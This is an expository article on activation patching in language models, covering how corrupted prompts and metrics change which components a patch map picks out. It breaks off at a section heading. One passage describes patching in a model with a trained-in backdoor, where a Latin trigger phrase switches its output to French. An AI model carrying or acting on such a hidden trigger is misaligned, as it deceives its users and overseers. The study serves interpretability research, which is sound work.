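# Activation patching: how the choice of corruption and metric changes which components appear responsible

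## What activation patching does and what a patch map shows

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves some of its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. They then run the network on a second input, replace the matching activations with the saved ones, and measure how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies how the components of trained networks produce their behaviour. Researchers use it mostly on language models.

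### Inside a language model

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. From then on every token position carries a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream: at any depth in the model it is the original embedding plus everything that the earlier layers have added. Each layer adds two things to the stream at every position:

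stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of its attention heads + output of its MLP

Attention heads move information between positions. A head weights the current token and each earlier one by how strongly it "attends" to them, reads from their streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current position's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on one position at a time.

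After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into raw scores, called logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

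Patching is practical because each attention head and each MLP adds its own vector to the residual stream. An experimenter can replace one vector without changing the others, at least until later layers take the altered stream as input.

### Three runs and a map

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome".

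1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the experimenter saves the activations of the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. Everything after that component then computes as usual.

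The patching effect is the difference between the patched run and the corrupted run on some chosen score, or metric. If the metric is the probability of "Paris", the effect is how much the patch raised that probability. If it is the logit difference, meaning the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", Zhang and Nanda also divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

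An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 points in the clean run, trails by 4 in the corrupted run, and trails by only 2 after the patch restores one head's clean activation. The patch has recovered 2 of the 8 points between the two runs, so its effect is 0.25. A negative effect means the patch pushed the model further from "Paris".

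Researchers then repeat the third run for every component of interest. The model GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so testing every head takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts. A patch map shows the effects, averaged over many pairs, as a grid with layers on one axis and heads on the other. Other maps put token positions on one axis. Testing every component of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes estimate the effects from gradients instead. Ferrando and colleagues describe one such method that scores every connection in the network with two forward passes and one backward pass.

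A bright cell marks a component that carries the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English, name a landmark and call for a place, so a component that deals only with those shared features has nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching it has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, count this as an advantage over deleting components, because the experimenter can choose what to vary. In their example, patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" into its English counterpart shows where the model stores the language of the prompt.

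A clean activation also depends on the clean activations before it. In the clean run, a head in layer 20 receives clean input from every layer below, so restoring its output can bring back "Paris" even if the head only passes along what earlier components computed. The effect also includes every route from the head to the output, direct or through later layers.

### Where the method came from

The idea behind activation patching is older than language models. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considered a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that comes through the aspirin, Pearl proposed withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. Any resulting change is the indirect effect, and the aspirin is the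 mediator. This is hard to measure in people because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

One can run a neural network on the same sentence repeatedly. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study how neurons and attention heads mediate gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 small assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. To measure a neuron's contribution to that shift, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". They replaced heads' attention weights in the same way, using sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, and plotted the effects for all 144 heads as a heat map. Most of the effect came from a few heads in the middle layers,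 and changing ten heads together matched the effect of changing all 144.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) arrived at the same operation with a different aim in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They started with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows, then swapped activations between inputs to test whether the network responded as the algorithm would. The three-run method has since been used beyond text-only models. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applies it to one attention head at a time in models that take both images and text.

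### Two test cases

Much of the evidence about how patching behaves comes from two tasks. In one, factual recall, the model completes a statement such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with the right word, here "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a model stores such facts. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters), using 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens rather than swapping in a different subject, and the average probability of the correct answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%.

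Meng and colleagues then restored clean activations one place at a time. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise. Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored runs of ten adjacent layers. At the subject's last token, restoring MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention layers recovered only 1.6. From this they argued that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

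In the second task, the model completes text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where a sensible continuation is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this grammatical task indirect object identification (IOI) and studies it in GPT-2 small. In its notation, IO is the indirect object ("Mary"), and S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject ("John"). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred IO to the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A logit difference of 3.56 makes IO about 35 times as probable as the subject.

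A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as carrying out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. In outline, it detects which name has occurred twice, steers attention away from that name and outputs the other one. The table lists the classes of head that matter most for what follows. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with heads and layers both numbered from zero.

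| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | two with a clear effect | At S2, attend to S1 and write that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | two with a clear effect | At S2, attend to the token just after S1 and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token of the prompt, attend to S2 and turn the Name Movers away from S1 and S2 |
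| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to IO and copy that name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the Name Movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The circuit also includes Previous Token Heads, which prepare the input that the Induction Heads use, and Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over the copying if an experimenter disables the regular Name Movers. It is unclear why a model would have heads that work against the right answer, but Wang and colleagues guess that these Negative Name Movers help it hedge, which lowers its training loss when it is wrong.

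IOI is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the reasons: the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there is a published circuit to compare with. The circuit makes IOI useful for judging patch maps, since one can check whether a map picks out the heads it should. But it is an imperfect standard because Wang and colleagues identified it through their own patching experiments. They mainly used path patching, a variant in which the patched activation reaches only chosen later components.

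### One technique, many names

Activation patching has several names, and they do not always refer to the same procedure. Zhang and Nanda list "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms for it, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats all three terms as synonyms, but many authors use them more narrowly.

The most important distinction is the direction of copying. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour, while noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break it. The two are not symmetric. "Resample ablation" usually means noising. "Causal tracing" can mean denoising in general or only the version Meng and colleagues used, which adds random noise to the embeddings, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*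 (2021) defines an interchange intervention as running the model on a base input with chosen variables set to the values they would have under a source input. Either input can be the clean one, so the term covers both directions.

The term "activation patching" is ambiguous, and two papers can use it for opposite experiments. Zhang and Nanda define it as patching into the corrupted run. Ferrando and colleagues write their general formula with the patch going into the run on the original prompt, and they also count replacing an activation with a mean or zeros as patching.

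### What the experimenter has to choose

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four ingredients of a patching experiment: a clean input, a corrupted input, a site or set of sites, and a metric. That leaves out the direction and the replacement value. Before filling in the first cell of the Eiffel Tower map, an experimenter has to settle at least the following:

- What the corrupted prompt is. It could name the Colosseum, or it could be the Eiffel Tower prompt with noise on its embeddings.
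- Which metric to use. The probability of "Paris" is one option and its lead over "Rome" is another.
- Which way to copy, from clean to corrupted or the reverse.
- How many components to patch in the same run. Meng and colleagues patched ten MLP layers at once, while a sweep over heads usually takes one at a time.
- What to write into the component. The usual candidates are its activation on another prompt, its average over a dataset, or zeros.

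None of these is a fact about the model, yet people read the finished map as if it were one. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), following Heimersheim and Nanda, correctly treats a patching result as evidence of a causal contribution under a specified setup. *Agentic Large Language Models* goes further and presents patching as a step towards "rigorous causal proof". Every cell is causal in the sense that overwriting that vector, on those prompts, changed that score by that amount. But "middle-layer MLPs recall facts" is a claim about how the model works when nobody is overwriting anything. If it is true, other reasonable ways of running the experiment should support it too. Zhang and Nanda varied the corruption and the metric on both test cases and got noticeably different results, which leaves open how much of a patch map describes the model rather than the method.

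## Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching measures effects by comparing a clean prompt with a corrupted one, so the choice of corrupted prompt limits what the results can show. Researchers usually create the corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the clean one or by replacing some of its words.

### How noise and replacement work

Gaussian noise corruption keeps the text of the clean prompt but adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that carry the key information, such as the subject of a factual statement. The experimenter draws the noise for each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. Each draw gives a slightly different corrupted run, so experimenters often average over several runs.

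Noise at 3σ leaves little of the original token. If the coordinates of an embedding vary around zero with variance σ², their variance after the noise is σ² + 9σ² = 10σ². Nine-tenths of that is noise, and the correlation between the noised embedding and the original is 1/√10, or about 0.32. In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer also encodes the token's position in the text, and the noise partly obscures that too. The surrounding words still suggest that a landmark or a name belongs there, but the model has very little information about which one.

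Meng and colleagues, who introduced this corruption, tested whether their results depended on the exact form of the noise. They tried uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ, and noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. Both disturbed the output enough for tracing. The uniform noise had a weaker effect, as expected from its standard deviation of only about 1.7σ. These tests suggest that the results don't depend heavily on the shape of the noise, but they don't compare noise with a different real sentence.

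In symmetric token replacement (STR), the experimenter swaps the key tokens for similar ones, for example replacing "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". Both prompts need the same number of tokens so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The corrupted prompt is an ordinary prompt that could equally have been the clean one. It also has its own answer, "Rome", which the logit difference can use as the wrong answer. A noised prompt has no such answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the replacement prompt's answer for both methods.

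With noise, then, an experimenter compares a known subject with almost no subject. With replacement, they compare one known subject with another.

### The peak in factual recall

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 paper was, to their knowledge, the first systematic study of how such choices affect patching. They ran both noise and replacement corruption on five tasks, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

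The factual recall experiments, mostly on GPT-2 XL, used 145 pairs of prompts assembled for the purpose. The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. For example, "Wii MotionPlus is developed by" (Nintendo) is paired with "Chromebook Pixel is developed by" (Google). Each prompt in a pair was used in turn as the clean prompt. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 49.0%.

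They then restored clean MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak nearly vanished under replacement, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher under noise. The smaller GPT-2 large showed the same gap.

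So when both prompts are ordinary text, there is much less evidence that middle-layer MLPs recall facts, though there is still some. Zhang and Nanda are careful not to call the results under noise illusory or overly inflated. Part of the gap may arise because an ordinary corrupted prompt introduces a competing fact. If that prompt is about the Chromebook Pixel, the layers outside the restored window keep adding evidence for Google, which the restored layers have to outweigh. Noise introduces no competing fact. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, both maps could be accurate and measure different things.

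Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak, either. Zhang and Nanda also tested arithmetic in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They showed it two worked examples followed by a problem to complete, and kept only the problems it got right. They corrupted the last problem by adding noise to its two numbers or by swapping them for other random numbers, then restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, replacement gave effects up to four times as concentrated as noise did. For multiplication, the two gave nearly equal concentration. A reader therefore can't correct for noise simply by discounting its peaks.

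### Which heads appear in IOI

For IOI, Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts and corrupted only S2, the second mention of the subject. In the sentence about John and Mary, replacement changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, while noise distorts it. They restored the output of one attention head at a time, at all positions, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect over all heads.

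The table shows the number of heads detected in each main class. KL divergence, the third metric, measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean run's.

| Corruption | Metric | Name Mover (of 3) | Duplicate Token (of 2) | S-Inhibition (of 4) | Negative Name Mover (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Replacement | Probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
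| Replacement | KL divergence | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two corruptions give different sets of heads for every metric, but how much the sets differ depends on the metric. With logit difference, they disagree only on head 3.0, a Duplicate Token Head that passes the threshold under noise but not under replacement. With probability or KL divergence, the S-Inhibition Head 8.10 and the Name Mover 9.9 pass only under replacement, while head 0.10 passes only under noise and has the wrong sign. The detection rule makes such differences look more clear-cut than they are, because a head can drop off the list when the spread of the other heads' effects changes, even if its own effect stays the same.

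Every head that Zhang and Nanda detected belongs to the published circuit. But no combination in the table detects 9.6 or 10.0, two of the three heads that write the answer in the circuit's last step, so someone with only these maps would have missed most of that step.

Noise did worse on another task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 45. Replacement changed 45 to 01, and noise garbled it. Head 8.11, which earlier work had also tied to this task, appeared with every metric under replacement and with none under noise. Heads 7.10 and 9.1 appeared under both corruptions with every metric, but the lists otherwise had little in common, and the noise maps showed hardly any localisation. On a third task, a tiny model had to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function. Two heads stood out in every version. With probability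 as the metric, noise and replacement both gave only those two, but with logit difference, noise also gave scattered others. Strong enough effects seem to appear even when the corruption is poorly chosen, while weaker ones appear in some versions and not others.

### Whether noise breaks the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. The model wasn't trained on noised embeddings, so later layers receive inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those they were trained on, and components may stop working as they usually do. A patch can then measure how well a component works on these abnormal inputs as well as what it contributes to the task.

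Their evidence comes from IOI, and they call it tentative. On clean prompts, the Name Movers put 0.58 of their attention on IO on average. Replacement swaps the roles of the two names, and the Name Movers' attention follows the swap. Under noise, their attention splits between the names, with 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1. The split proves little by itself, because if S2 is unreadable, nothing in the sentence shows which name came twice, and a circuit that is working normally might well divide its attention.

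A stronger test is to restore the missing signal by patching in the S-Inhibition Heads' clean outputs. These heads steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, so the patch should repair the behaviour. Under replacement, it returns the normalised logit difference to 1.04, slightly above its clean value, and the Name Movers' attention nearly to normal. Under noise, it brings the logit difference only to 0.49, and the attention stays disturbed. If the missing name alone caused the gap between the two corruptions' results, the patch should have closed it. Zhang and Nanda guess that noise also sends corrupted information to the Name Movers by other routes.

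Head 0.10 is the clearest oddity. Under noise, restoring it appears to hurt the model's performance, although it acts as a Duplicate Token Head and should help. The head is in the first layer, where it reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappears in those runs. A researcher who had only a map like this could easily conclude that the head works against the right answer.

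The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still complete the prompt correctly, which leaves nothing for a patch to restore. The noise therefore has to be strong enough to remove the answer but not so strong that the model stops working normally, and one level may not do both.

### A patch traces only what differs

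Replacement avoids most of these problems, but it requires choosing which tokens to replace and what to replace them with. This choice matters because patching doesn't detect components that do the same job in both runs, even if the behaviour depends on them. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can't find any components that indicate that the answer should be a country.

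Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions for IOI and what each one traces. The clean prompt is "John and Mary … John", and the answer is "Mary".

| Change to the names | Example | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| New names in the same pattern | Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| Repeat the other name | John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and where it stands |
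| Exchange the names throughout | Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not where it stands |
| Repeat neither name | John and Mary … Alice | Features specific to IOI, such as a name being a repeat |
| Change all the names | Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the components that matter for the task |

Repeating the other name and exchanging the names throughout are easy to confuse, because both corruptions change the answer from "Mary" to "John". Repeating the other name gives "John and Mary … Mary", which also moves the answer from the second name to the first. Exchanging the names gives "Mary and John … Mary", where the answer is still the second name. A head that tracks only the position of the indirect object therefore differs between the clean and corrupted runs only when the other name is repeated. Running both corruptions would separate position from identity, which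 neither can do alone.

The same reasoning helps explain why Zhang and Nanda missed most of the Name Movers. In their main experiment, the corrupted prompt kept both names in place but repeated the other one. The S-Inhibition Heads pass on which name is repeated, and one of them can redirect several Name Movers at once. Restoring a single Name Mover changes only that head's own contribution, which was probably too small to pass the threshold for every Name Mover except 9.9.

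Another corruption changes S1 and IO to two unrelated names and leaves S2 alone, which gives a prompt like "Alice and Bob … John". The correct answer, "Mary", no longer appears anywhere in the prompt. Restoring an S-Inhibition Head can still steer the Name Movers, but they have no "Mary" to copy. To restore the answer, the patched activation must itself carry the name, as the clean output of a Name Mover does.

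The results fit this account. With logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected all three Name Movers, both Negative Name Movers, and no other heads. When they added noise to S1 and IO instead, they detected the same five heads. Most other combinations also detected all three Name Movers, but replacement scored by probability detected only one of them, head 9.9. No combination detected any S-Inhibition Heads.

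For IOI scored by logit difference, the choice of which tokens to corrupt mattered much more than the choice between noise and replacement. Switching between noise and replacement added or removed only one head from the list of important heads, while changing the tokens made the experiment identify Name Movers instead of S-Inhibition Heads. Both sets are part of the published circuit, so an experimenter who ran only one of the two experiments would have missed one of them.

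The effect also appears in models other than GPT-2 small. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions using two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that moves the correct answer's letter and one that moves its content. One experiment copies the residual stream at the end of each option into the option with the same letter in the corrupted prompt. On a scale where 1 is full restoration, this patch scored 0.94 in Llama-3.2-3B when the letters had moved, but only 0.18 when the content had. In Qwen3-8B, the scores were 0.72 and 0.91. How important the patch appears therefore depends on the corruption, and the corruption that gives the higher score differs between the two models.

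In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) varied the corruption in a similar way for the task of counting a letter in a word, using models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. One of their clean prompts is "The number of a's in apple is". They corrupted the word ("apple" to "ada"), the letter ("a" to "p"), or both. Changing either one alone changes the count. A head that carries only the letter should therefore appear when the letter changes but not when only the word does, and a head that carries the finished count should appear under either change.

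In Qwen2.5-3B, over 1,000 samples, Datta and colleagues found no such head. Whichever part of the prompt they changed, individual heads restored less than 5% in most cases, and these effects were spread over many layers. One late head had a consistently negative effect of around 10 to 15%. They conclude that no specialised head routes information about letters, and testing three different contrasts makes that conclusion firmer than testing one would. However, the models are bad at the task, with accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model preferred the right answer on the clean prompt and the corruption lowered that preference by more than 0.5 logits. This filter is sensible, but the resulting maps describe the minority of cases in which the input made a real difference in the right direction.

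### Comparisons on larger models

Researchers still use noise on models larger than those Zhang and Nanda studied. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied it at 3σ to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of these are masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens rather than writing from left to right. In all four models, they found the familiar peak in early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. They also located this region using gradients and by disabling MLPs. These results make it more likely that the region matters in these models, but not that it would stand out as much if they swapped in another real subject instead of adding noise.

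Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared two corruptions directly in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a backdoor during training, so that a nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. Their usual corruption replaced the phrase's embeddings with noise, but 6 of 10 outputs were then degenerate text, such as repeated characters and bits of code, rather than English. They therefore repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts in which common English words, such as "the" and "of", replaced the phrase.

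The choice of corruption made little difference for most of the model. Restoring the residual stream at the last token in layers 7, 15 or 31, or restoring the output of the last MLP, gave results that agreed to within about 3 percentage points under the two corruptions. But in layer 3, restoring the stream recovered 1% of the French signal under noise and 47% with the neutral words.

The score's denominator, the gap in logit difference to be recovered, does not explain the result. The median French-minus-English logit difference was about 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with neutral words, so the gap was about 6.4 for noise and 7.9 for neutral words. That difference is too small, and the larger gap would lower the neutral-word score relative to the noise score, the opposite of what was observed. Kulumba and colleagues suggest instead that attention heads in layers 4 to 7 still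 have to read the trigger's positions after the patch, and under noise those positions contain garbage. Their noise was not the standard kind, because they replaced the embeddings with noise at one standard deviation instead of adding noise at three. Even so, the problem appears where the IOI results would suggest, in the layers that read the noised tokens most directly.

The largest models in such a comparison are vision-language models, which take an image and text as input. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, tested three of them, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on judging whether a request is safe given an image. The images in each pair differ in only one small region, such as a traffic light that turns red. They compared these pairs with noise at three standard deviations, added to the embeddings of the whole unsafe image.

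The noise changed the verdict in only 62 of 198 runs, and it moved the logit difference much less than the edited image did. In the largest model, for instance, the median change was 2.7 with noise and 8.6 with the edited image. In the runs where the verdict did change, the maps agreed well. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues looked for the first layer at which restoring the last token brings back more than half of the verdict. This was layer 45, 19 and 24 in the three models with noise, and 44, 18 and 26 with the image pairs. This is good evidence that noise can correctly locate a late stage of processing. However, one may have to discard most of the runs to get that result, and the remaining runs may not be typical.

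Agreement between two corruptions means less when the result is close to zero, because many unreliable measurements would also give a result near zero. *Where To Look?* (2026) compares two ways of degrading an image, blur and a noise process from diffusion models, and finds almost no correlation between causal importance and spatial alignment under either. Most of the correlations were below 0.1, and for one model the correlation was 0.04 with diffusion noise and −0.02 with blur. Both corruptions also destroy detail, so the comparison does not cover intact images with a different meaning.

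### How to choose

For most experiments the choice can go in this order.

1. Decide which piece of information to locate, and change only that. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for logic problems by altering a fact or a rule while keeping the format and length of the prompt. If the task depends on several pieces of information, as IOI does, make a separate contrast for each.

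2. Use token replacement if there is a natural substitute with the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda recommend it whenever possible, and the later comparisons support them. Check the length with the model's own tokenizer, since two words that look alike can split differently. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted prompts in four ways, but in their pretrained models they patched only the replaced and misspelled ones. Deleting words or inserting sentences would have put the positions out of line.

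3. Run both prompts without a patch and see whether the answer changes. It often won't. Garg and Beck found that models with 1 to 32 billion parameters could still answer correctly after an experimenter had deleted, replaced or misspelled words in the prompt. If the gap between the two runs is close to zero, the normalised effect divides by almost nothing and can take any value. A minimum gap like the one Datta and colleagues set prevents this, and the write-up should give the number of pairs it removed.

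4. Fall back on noise if replacement is not workable. Zhang and Nanda accept it when tokens don't align or there is nothing similar to swap in. Long passages are a reasonable case. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports an experiment that added noise to an analyst's whole presentation in a model with 64 layers. Its score averages over 10 draws, and extreme values are capped because in some conditions the noise hardly changed the model's estimate. Anyone using noise should also read some of the corrupted outputs, try more than one noise level and repeat part of the sweep with real words. Findings about the earliest layers need the most caution.

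5. Start narrow and finish wide. A narrow contrast changes one thing, which makes it easier to tell what each component tracks, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for exploring. Once there is a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to use. For IOI that means changing all three names, then replacing the activations outside the circuit and checking that the model still gives the right name. A narrow contrast can't serve for this, because any component that handles only what the two prompts share could be missing from the circuit without affecting the result.

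## Choosing the metric

After choosing the two prompts, the experimenter needs a metric for how far each patch moves the output. The usual metrics are all computed from the same logits, but they can produce quite different results from the same patched runs, and a component that stands out under one metric may not show up under another.

### Definitions and formulas

In the table, c is the correct answer to the clean prompt and w is a chosen wrong answer, usually the answer to the corrupted prompt. In the Eiffel Tower example, c is "Paris" and w is "Rome". Logarithms are natural.

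| Metric | Score for one run | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(c) | P_patched(c) − P_corrupted(c) |
| Log probability | log P(c) | log P_patched(c) − log P_corrupted(c) |
| Logit difference | LD = logit(c) − logit(w) | (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) |
| KL divergence | D(P_clean ‖ P) = sum over tokens t of P_clean(t) × log(P_clean(t) / P(t)) | D(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched) |
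| Rank | Position of c when tokens are in order of logit | Rank_corrupted − Rank_patched |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which c ranks first | Accuracy_patched − Accuracy_corrupted |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It weights each token by its probability in the clean run.

Experimenters usually normalise only the logit difference, but other metrics can be normalised the same way. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) reports the normalised logit difference alongside the normalised log probabilities of the right answer (c) and the wrong answer (w). Before normalisation, the logit difference equals log P(c) − log P(w).

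Some tasks have several right answers. Zhang and Nanda score continuations of "from the year 1745 to 17" by adding up the logits of all the years above 45 and subtracting those of all the years below it. If the groups differ in size, this score can change even when the probabilities don't. There are 54 two-digit numbers above 45 and 45 below it, so adding 1 to every logit raises the score by 9 without changing any probability. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, uses a safer metric. It adds up the probabilities of the approving words ("Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms) and of the disapproving words separately, then takes the difference between the logarithms of the two totals. For answers longer than one token, *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores only the first token, which works as long as the two answers begin with different tokens.

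### Why probability distorts effects

A component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a linear function of that stream. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. It can't do the same to a probability, because how much the probability changes depends on its starting value. The table shows the result of adding 2 to the correct answer's logit while the other logits stay fixed.

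| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in probability | Gain in log probability | Gain in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2 |

The same contribution to the logit difference can change the answer's probability by 6, 46 or 4 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. Log probability doesn't understate contributions when the answer is unlikely, but it hardly changes once the answer's probability is close to 1. In Heimersheim and Nanda's plot for GPT-2 medium, a modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability, after which both probability and log probability level off.

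The distortion can be severe in newer models, which are often very confident. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had Qwen3-4B classify goals as short-term or long-term. For goals about careers and mastering skills, the logit difference averaged 14.1 on clean prompts and −13.5 on corrupted ones. If a pair had exactly those values and only the two answers were possible, a head that recovered a fifth of the gap, which would be a lot for a single head, would raise the probability of the right answer to about 0.03%. Recovering 40% of the gap would raise it to 8%, and 60% would raise it to 96%. A probability map of this task would show almost nothing except the few patches that recover around half the gap or more. *Rule vs. Consequence* gives a similar reason for working with logits. In 59% of its examples, the model gave "Acceptable" a probability below 0.1, so shifts in probability were negligible.

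Dividing by the starting probability exaggerates the differences between layers even more. For the arithmetic task, Zhang and Nanda also tried a metric from Stolfo and colleagues that includes the term (P_patched(c) − P_corrupted(c)) / P_corrupted(c). Under token replacement it gave an extremely sharp peak, because the denominator is the tiny probability of the right answer in the corrupted run. If that probability is 0.001, patches that raise it to 0.01 and 0.02 score 9 and 19 on this term, although the right answer remains very unlikely in both cases.

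Rank and accuracy don't register changes that fail to cross a threshold. Suppose each of eight heads adds 1 to the logit difference, and the corrupted run starts at −4. Restoring any one head leaves the wrong answer ahead, so accuracy gives all eight an effect of zero. If the run had started at −0.5, restoring any one would have flipped the answer, and that head would have looked decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous metrics for exploring. They accept discrete metrics for confirming a circuit, because the aim there is to check that the model still gets the answer right.

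### Token positions in factual recall

The metric affects one of the best-known claims from patching, that models recall a fact while processing the last token of its subject. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token position in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

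| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token dominates under both corruptions when the metric is probability. With logit difference, it is only slightly ahead under replacement and falls behind under noise. The same tendency appeared with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

The curve of the softmax function probably explains much of this. When the right answer starts out unlikely, its probability rises faster and faster as its logit increases. Starting from a probability of 0.01, adding 2 to the logit raises the probability about 3.6 times as much as adding 1 does. If the last token's effects are somewhat larger in logits, they will look much larger in probability. Zhang and Nanda don't test this explanation, but it would mean that the last token matters most at some layers by a much smaller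 margin than the probability map suggests.

### Components that lower the right answer

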